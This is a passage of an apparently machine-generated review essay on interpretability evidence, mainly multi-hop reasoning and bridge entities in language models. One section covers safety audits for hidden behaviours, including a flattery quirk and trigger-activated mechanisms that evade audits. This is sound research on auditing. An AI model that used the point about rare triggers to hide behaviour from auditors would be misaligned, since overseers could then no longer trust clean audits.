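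The rule is deliberately asymmetric, since a positive result supports the mechanism only if it passes a strict control, while a negative result never counts against it. This protects against overconfident claims of absence but makes claims of presence hard to refute, because a supporter can always suggest another place to look. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, although three included a partial check.

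The rule also conflicts with how evidence works, because if passing a test would make V more likely, failing it must make V less likely, even if only slightly. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 40%, one failure lowered the probability of V from 50% to 39%. Five failures would lower it to 9% if the tests were independent. If all five tests use linear maps, they may miss V for the same reason, in which case the later failures add little evidence.

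We can say "not established" when a test of unknown sensitivity fails to find V, and "absent" when there is good evidence of one of the four kinds. A claim of absence should specify the variable, the range of inputs and the forms of storage it covers. People who claim that V is present should also say beforehand what result would change their minds.

### A negative result with fixed criteria

Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, came close to this standard. The language model Qwen3-4B read about containers that were empty or held one of four colours, and about actions such as filling a container with red. Yang asked whether the model has a reusable map for each action a,

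A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a

where W_a is a matrix and b_a a vector. The map should turn the state before the action into the state after it, including for containers that played no part in the fitting. Applying two maps in turn should give the state after two actions. Yang fixed the thresholds before seeing the results.

To check that the test could succeed, Yang built an artificial state of 64 numbers that recorded the order of five objects and changed by exactly such maps. The test recovered the maps almost perfectly. When Yang added noise with 80% of the signal's strength, the average error for one action was 0.15, well below the limit of 0.50.

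Yang then distorted the artificial state in two ways that kept the underlying action exact but prevented a single map from fitting every case. With the distortions at full strength, 23 of 30 trials crossed at least one failure threshold, one short of the preset target, so Yang calls the calibration limited. The trials also show that a negative result could mislead, because a network that carried out each action exactly but encoded new containers in different coordinates would fail the test.

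For Qwen, an error of 1 means the map does no better than assuming nothing changed. At layer 28, the average error for one action was 0.519, and only 4 of the 15 combinations of action and dataset were below the limit of 0.50, so the verdict was "not supported". With a limit of 0.58, all 15 would have passed. Refitting the maps later with more data reduced the average error to 0.474, but Yang left the original verdict in place. For two actions in a row, the error was 0.811 before refitting and 0.798 afterwards, and neither version passed in any dataset. The verdict on combined actions is therefore much more secure than the verdict on single actions, which depends on a narrow margin.

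The model did have information about the containers. A probe at the same layer read their states with 83% accuracy, compared with 21% for a control, and changing those states changed the model's output. Combining maps may also be unnecessary in this task, since filling a container with blue erases the effect of having filled it with red. Using only the last action's map gave a smaller error (0.685) than using both.

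The evidence supports the conclusion that no single linear map per action, of the kind tested, accounts for these updates at the final token in layer 28. Yang lists other tokens, attention pathways and the model's stored attention data as "not tested", which keeps them separate from the places where a test failed.

### What a clean safety audit supports

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and a search finds nothing. If the search detects 58.0% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to 4.5%. If it detects 22.2%, the probability falls only to 8.0%. If a search with that lower detection rate also has a false-alarm rate of 20%, the probability is 9.8%, barely below the original 10%. Real audits may detect fewer behaviours than the benchmark suggests, because the benchmark allows ten guesses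 and an auditor may have to make a single accusation.

Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, so it is hard to know which detection rate to use. An auditor worried about a model that conceals things well should assume a rate no higher than the one for the hardest group.

Repeating a search with the same tools helps less than running independent searches, because the repeats tend to miss the same things. If 16 searches were independent and each had a 22.2% chance of success, they would all miss the behaviour only about 2% of the time, but that chance tends to be higher when the searches share tools. With chat alone, the agent rarely identified models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write the user's messages revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs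 on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Adding a different tool can therefore help more than repeating the same search many times.

An audit that finds no deceptive behaviour does not establish that the model contains no deceptive mechanism. A mechanism that activates only on a rare trigger may produce no suspicious behaviour during the audit. Auditors could rule it out by showing that a different mechanism explains the model's behaviour, but they would have to account for everything the model does. They could also test for the failures it would cause, but they would need some idea of the trigger. In theory, a network can contain hidden structure that no efficient inspection would find.

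An auditor can honestly report only that a particular search found nothing, and how often that search finds comparable behaviours when they are present. The best way to measure this would be to plant behaviours in some copies of the audited model, leave other copies unchanged, and not tell the auditors which are which. This would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for that model, but only for the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to plant.

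## The intermediate answer in two-hop questions

Researchers call "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" a two-hop question because it joins two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Most people would work out the answer by way of Texas, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning may mention Texas, but many models can also give the answer as the next word. When a model does this, Texas is an internal variable, like V in the parity networks, and the model may or may not compute it.

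A model could reach Austin in three ways:

- **By steps.** It finds Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas.
- **Directly.** It has learned to link "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin", perhaps because the words often occur together, and never computes Texas.
- **Both at once.** Each route adds something to the score for "Austin".

Suppose we replace the model's internal representation of Texas with its representation of California. If the model first identifies the state and then its capital, it should now answer "Sacramento". If it goes directly from the question to the answer, it should still answer "Austin". If it uses both routes, the answer depends on which is stronger.

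*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that researchers began testing large pretrained models for bridge entities in 2024. Sohee Yang and colleagues found signs of the bridge on prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", but weaker signs of the second step. Eden Biran and colleagues located the bridge in early layers and the second step in later ones. They also corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers by copying a state from a late layer back into an earlier one. One explanation is that the models had found the bridge too late to use it. But copying a state back also gives a model extra layers to work with, which might help whether or not it uses the bridge.

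### Replacing Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To get around superposition, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, few of which are active at once and many of which are easy to interpret. They drew a graph of how the features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

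The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the California features. When they activated these features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

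On this prompt, the evidence supports the view that the model represents Texas and uses it to answer, and it rules out a purely direct route. A dormant pathway is unlikely to explain the results, because suppressing features that were active in the ordinary run also had the predicted effects. But the researchers also found a shortcut working alongside the two steps, and the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes. Measuring that would require removing only the Texas features, on many prompts of this kind, and seeing how much of the right answer's lead remains.

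We also can't tell from one prompt how common the two steps are. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The later swaps through the Jacobian lens are better evidence because they covered 50 prompts and worked in more than half of the trials on each Claude model.

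*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter swap in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The prompts are puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the model must infer from the examples that it should name the capital of the country each place is in. For Oshawa, the bridge is Canada and the answer is Ottawa. Other puzzles start from universities or landmarks, or ask for the country's telephone code.

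The researchers copied the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from a donor puzzle into a base puzzle of a different kind. For example, the donor puzzle might ask for a telephone code and end with EPFL, a Swiss university, while the base puzzle asks for a capital and ends with Birmingham. If the heads carry the country, the model should answer "Bern", which is wrong for both puzzles. In swaps from universities and codes to cities and capitals, the predicted capital reached the model's top ten at least 73% of the time and came first more than 40% of the time. Before the swap, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

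The donor run would have produced a telephone code, so the heads can't simply have transferred a finished answer. This is strong evidence that the country is present and that later layers can combine it with whatever the puzzle requires. When the predicted capital didn't rank first, other heads may still have been carrying the original country. The smaller Gemma-2-2B, which was much less accurate, had only a weaker and noisier version of the same circuit. In the larger model, the circuit mattered more when the prompt included more examples, so the model might rely on the country less when it answers an ordinary question with no examples. Repeating the swap on ordinary questions would show whether it does.

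### Chains of invented facts

It is hard to rule out that a commercial model learned a particular answer directly, because nobody knows exactly what text it was trained on. Training a small model from scratch on invented facts avoids this problem. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with the smallest GPT-2 architecture. The largest dataset had 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Its questions had up to four hops, and a two-hop question was "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

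The model learned all the single facts in training, but it needed many examples of how to combine them. About 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new ones. With the same number of four-hop questions, it was right 2% of the time, and it needed 2 million to reach 100%. This dataset has 16 million possible four-hop questions, so the model was answering questions it had never seen, which it could not do with a table of memorised questions.

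The researchers then looked for the bridge entities, the three people in the middle of each four-hop chain. They trained linear probes at every layer and token after the starting name. Only the probes at the last token before the answer could consistently identify all three people and the answer. Each had 100 possible values, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

To test whether the output relied on this information, they took 3,000 held-out questions and replaced the state above the last token with the state from another question whose chain differed by only one person. When the first person differed, the swap lowered the probability of the right answer most in layer 1. When the second person differed, the effect was mainly in layers 2 and 3, and for later people it was in deeper layers. If the person who differs is a bridge, both questions have the same answer, so the drop in probability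 can't come from importing a different answer.

The evidence supports the view that the bridges are present and that the model looks them up in order. It rules out memorised answers and makes it unlikely that the model skips a bridge. However, the imported state may also have carried a different relation, which could by itself have lowered the probability of the right answer. A swap that should produce a predicted new answer, as in the Gemma experiment, would rule this out.

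Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers. If a model's attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from, then for some sets of relations it needs

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers to answer questions with k hops. Here p is the number of bits used for each activation, d is the length of the residual stream's vector and H is the number of attention heads per layer. They suggest that finding the bridges layer by layer may therefore be unavoidable. But the bound is very weak at this scale. With 16-bit numbers, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, it demands a second layer only for chains of more than 1,179,648 hops. It also says nothing about what the layers compute, so it doesn't show that the task requires the bridge.

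### A bridge that the network can read but not use

If a decodable bridge meant that a model was working in steps, the bridge should become decodable when the model learns to combine facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this by following an eight-layer GPT-2 through training on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own. Some facts, the "practised" ones, also appeared in two-hop training questions, while the "isolated" ones never did.

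The network went through three stages. The table shows how often the logit lens could read the bridge from layer 5 at the position of the word for the first relation.

| Stage | New two-hop questions it can answer | Bridge read, first fact practised | Bridge read, first fact isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| 2 | both facts practised | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| 3 | also those with an isolated first fact | 99.9% | 99.8% |

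In stage 1 the network answers its training questions correctly because it has memorised them. The lens can already read the bridge more than 90% of the time, but the network can't use it to answer a new question. In stage 2 the network still fails on questions that start with an isolated fact, although the lens reads their bridges 81.3% of the time. Ye and colleagues report no significant gap between the two kinds of fact at this stage. This fits the results of their other decoding method, in which they insert the state into another question and let the network run on. That method succeeds 99.9% and 98.6% of the time. Their claim fits the figures in the table less well, but both sets of results show that the network may be unable to use a bridge that can be read.

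A swap between questions tracked the network's abilities much better. Suppose the donor question is "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and the base question is "the largest city in the state containing Oakland". If we move the donor's bridge, Texas, into the base question, a network that works by steps should answer "Houston", the largest city in that state. In stage 1 such swaps almost never worked. They began to work when the network could answer new questions, and they worked mainly in the middle layers above the first relation.

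The form of the bridge changed in between. In stage 1 the network represented the same entity differently depending on which fact led to it, and later these representations came to point in similar directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same in a similar network. They replaced the bridge's state with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training this made the network answer incorrectly, but later it answered correctly despite the replacement. This change came at about the same time as the network began to succeed on new questions.

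In stage 1, then, the bridge is present but the two-step mechanism is absent. An analyst with only the lens and the correct answers to the training questions would have got this wrong.

It is also possible to overlook a bridge that the network does represent. In one variation, Ye and colleagues trained a network without any of the single facts, so it never had to name a bridge. It still learned to answer new two-hop questions, though more slowly, and its representations of each bridge still came to resemble one another. That training doesn't teach the network to turn the bridge into a word, so a lens might well miss it.

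Even in stage 3, both networks failed whenever the second fact was isolated. They had learned both facts and had the bridge in a reusable form, but couldn't get from the bridge to the answer. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the upper layers. When the network learns an isolated fact, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In support of this, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final state almost perfectly on single facts, but much less well on two-hop questions. Training the upper layers to look up isolated facts from internal states, without any two-hop examples, made the network much better at these questions. So the mechanism is present only for practised second facts, and testing the network on other facts was enough to show this.

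### Answers that appear before the bridge

A model that works in steps should find the bridge before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this order in two pretrained models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on real questions with two to four hops. They read internal states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a different prompt designed to elicit a description, then searches the model's output for the entity of interest.

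They analysed questions where the model had answered both the full question and each single step correctly. This excludes the clearest kind of shortcut, where a model answers the full question correctly without knowing one of the facts. For Llama 3, they then counted how often the final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge.

| Hops | Correctly answered questions | Questions where both entities were readable | Answer readable before the first bridge |
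|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 609 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 330 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 275 | 116 | 69.8% |

On average, the bridge appeared before the answer in two-hop questions, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge first appeared above the question's subject around layer 5, and the answer appeared above the last token around layer 10. For four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

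Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many related facts in its early layers, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. Several routes can contribute to the answer at once. For the Dallas question, their formula becomes

P(Austin) ≈ P(steps) × P(Texas | Dallas, state) × P(Austin | Texas, capital) + P(direct) × P(Austin | direct) + other routes

This would explain why the answer tends to come early on longer questions. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, two steps both succeed 81% of the time and four steps all succeed only 66%, so a direct route can matter more when a question needs more steps.

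The percentages in the table are strong evidence that entities don't always become readable in the order of the steps, but weaker evidence about the order in which the model computes them. Patchscopes runs the state through more of the model's layers, which could complete a computation that was unfinished when the researchers took the state. Readings from early layers are also noisy, and a common country or city name can turn up by chance. When the researchers kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the four-hop gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with one filter and 0.2 with another.

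The model may also go on to use the bridge even when the answer appears early. Disrupting early states above the last tokens had a much weaker effect in Llama 3 than disrupting states above the subject. In the less capable GPT-J, it had a stronger effect. Llama 3's answers therefore seem to depend less on an early guess at the end of the prompt. For these questions, we can rule out a strict sequence in which the bridge becomes readable before the answer, but we can't rule out that the bridge is present. The missing test is to swap the bridge on questions where the answer appeared first and see whether the answer changes to match.

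The director of *Cape Fear* is a similar case, except that Khandelwal and Pavlick's lens never found the bridge at all. Their result makes a direct route from title to year plausible, but the model may still store the director in a form the lens can't read. A swap would be more informative, but a state taken from above another film's title still contains that title, so it could change the answer by the direct route. It would be better to insert a representation of Spielberg built from prompts that name no film, and check across many films whether the answer becomes 1946.

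### Intermediate answers over filler tokens

The searches described so far looked at the positions of the question's words or just before the answer. Brauer and colleagues added positions where computation could happen by putting meaningless tokens, such as dots or the numbers 1 to 50, between the question and the answer. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task used two-hop questions about letters, such as which letter comes last in the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The filler raised accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

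The filler tokens held intermediate answers. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, the two numbers were only weakly readable. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. As in the small networks, readable intermediate answers didn't mean the model could combine them.

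To recover intermediate values without knowing them in advance, the researchers collected the 50 strongest lens readings over the filler and asked a language model to pick out the likely values. Its picks were right 82% to 94% of the time across the models and tasks. When the researchers deleted the true values from the list, the language model no longer succeeded, which suggests that it had not worked out the answers from its own knowledge of the tasks.

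To test whether the models used these values, they also replaced the stored attention data for the filler tokens with data from a similar question. In problems that add a number to one recalled fact, the replacement moved the other question's answer from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the systems of equations, the other question's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it 6.4% of the time.

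These results support the conclusion that the intermediate values are present and affect the answer, though the low rates of complete change suggest that the models also carry the information elsewhere. They rule out the idea that the filler tokens contain no information. In the Haryana example, the direct test would be to replace the model's representation of the capital, Chandigarh, with that of another capital and check whether the model gives that city's last letter.

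### Ten hops with no visible intermediates

The hardest case to classify is a recurrent-depth transformer that answers much longer questions while showing none of its intermediate answers. This kind of model runs the same block of layers several times before it answers. In the single-author preprint *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained one with 30 million parameters and a block of four layers to reproduce a published model, using the same settings and random seed. It learned 2,000 facts about 200 invented entities, each with 10 relations, and then answered questions that chained these facts together.

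On 340 new questions with one to ten hops, the right answer reached the top of the model's ranking of its vocabulary 334 times. This small world has 2 trillion possible ten-hop questions, so the model can't have a table of them. One-hop questions typically took one run through the block, and ten-hop questions took four.

After each run, Lam-Muir applied the model's output step to its internal state, as the logit lens does, and recorded the rank of every entity along the chain. Under a criterion set in advance, the score for intermediate entities was 0.00 after every run, for all hop counts and training checkpoints.

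The answer, by contrast, appeared suddenly. In the run where it first ranked top, the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens typically grew by 5.8 to 8.0 points, depending on the number of hops. That is enough to make the leading token about 300 to 3,000 times more probable relative to the runner-up. The right answer overtakes the others in that run by definition, so only the size of the jump is informative. Lam-Muir compared the jump with the changes on 71 steps where the answer came close to the top without reaching it. In 96% of cases, the jump was larger than 90% of those changes.

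Lam-Muir also measured how sharply the state's direction turned when the answer arrived, relative to earlier steps. The ratio was 1.62 for the raw state and 1.46 after the rescaling that the model applies before its output. The second ratio was just below the threshold of 1.5 that Lam-Muir had set beforehand, so the paper reports the claim about the rescaled state as unconfirmed. Both ratios concern the arrival of the final answer, so this result has no bearing on the intermediates.

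The paper describes the model as composing its answers silently. Some kind of composition is hard to avoid, given the number of possible questions, but the readings don't show what form it takes. At least three possibilities remain:

- The model finds every entity in the chain but stores it in a form that the output step can't read.
- It finds some entities between two layers of the block, or above other tokens, where a reading of the answer position at the end of each run would miss them.
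- It takes two hops at a time and never finds the entities in between. There are 100 ordered pairs of relations, so 20,000 combined facts would cover every pair from every starting entity.

We can rule out intermediates that the output step could read from the states Lam-Muir examined. But "absent" would be too strong a verdict for the whole chain, and "missed" seems the most likely one for at least some of the entities. Lam-Muir also acknowledges that the evidence is narrow. It comes from one small architecture and one synthetic world, and the comparison between separately trained copies used the same random seed. The 71 comparison steps all came from questions with at least six hops. Lam-Muir also hasn't tested whether the sudden jump has any function, for instance by forcing the model to answer just before it.

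Recurrent models differ in how readable their bridges are. According to Lam-Muir, researchers could decode the bridge in DiscoLoop, a model for multi-hop questions that feeds word-like representations back into the loop along with its internal states, but could not decode intermediates in Huginn, another recurrent-depth model. Feeding back word-like representations may encourage DiscoLoop to store a bridge as a word. Zhang and colleagues also tried a looped version of their network, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. It could answer the questions with isolated second facts that the ordinary version could not. They attribute this to the weight sharing, which forces the network to produce the bridge in a form that the same layers can take as input. We can't infer from either case whether Lam-Muir's model has bridges, but together they show that a null result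 from one recurrent model doesn't carry over to others.

A follow-up paper, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026), used trained linear probes in place of the model's output step. Before the answer became visible, a probe picked it out of 40 candidates 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% in an untrained network. In a version trained on English-like sentences, the figures were 5.6% and 2.5%, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored 4.8%. So a little information about the answer is present before the answer becomes visible. But the probes tested for the final answer, so they don't show whether the intermediate answers are present. The paper also reports that, once the model trained on symbols had mastered five hops, it needed only one or two more passes through the training data for each additional hop up to ten. This would make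 sense if the model had learned a general step it could repeat, although Lam-Muir doesn't draw that conclusion from behaviour alone.

Training similar probes on the intermediate entities would be an easy next step, because the correct value of each is known. Lam-Muir considers a swap the more important test but has not yet reported one. The swap would take the model's state at the point where it should have reached a particular entity in one question, and insert that state into another question. If the model then applies the second question's remaining relations to that entity, and does so for many entities and chain lengths, the intermediates are present and the lens missed them. If the swap works only for every second entity in the chain, the model is probably taking two hops at a time, and the entities in between are absent.
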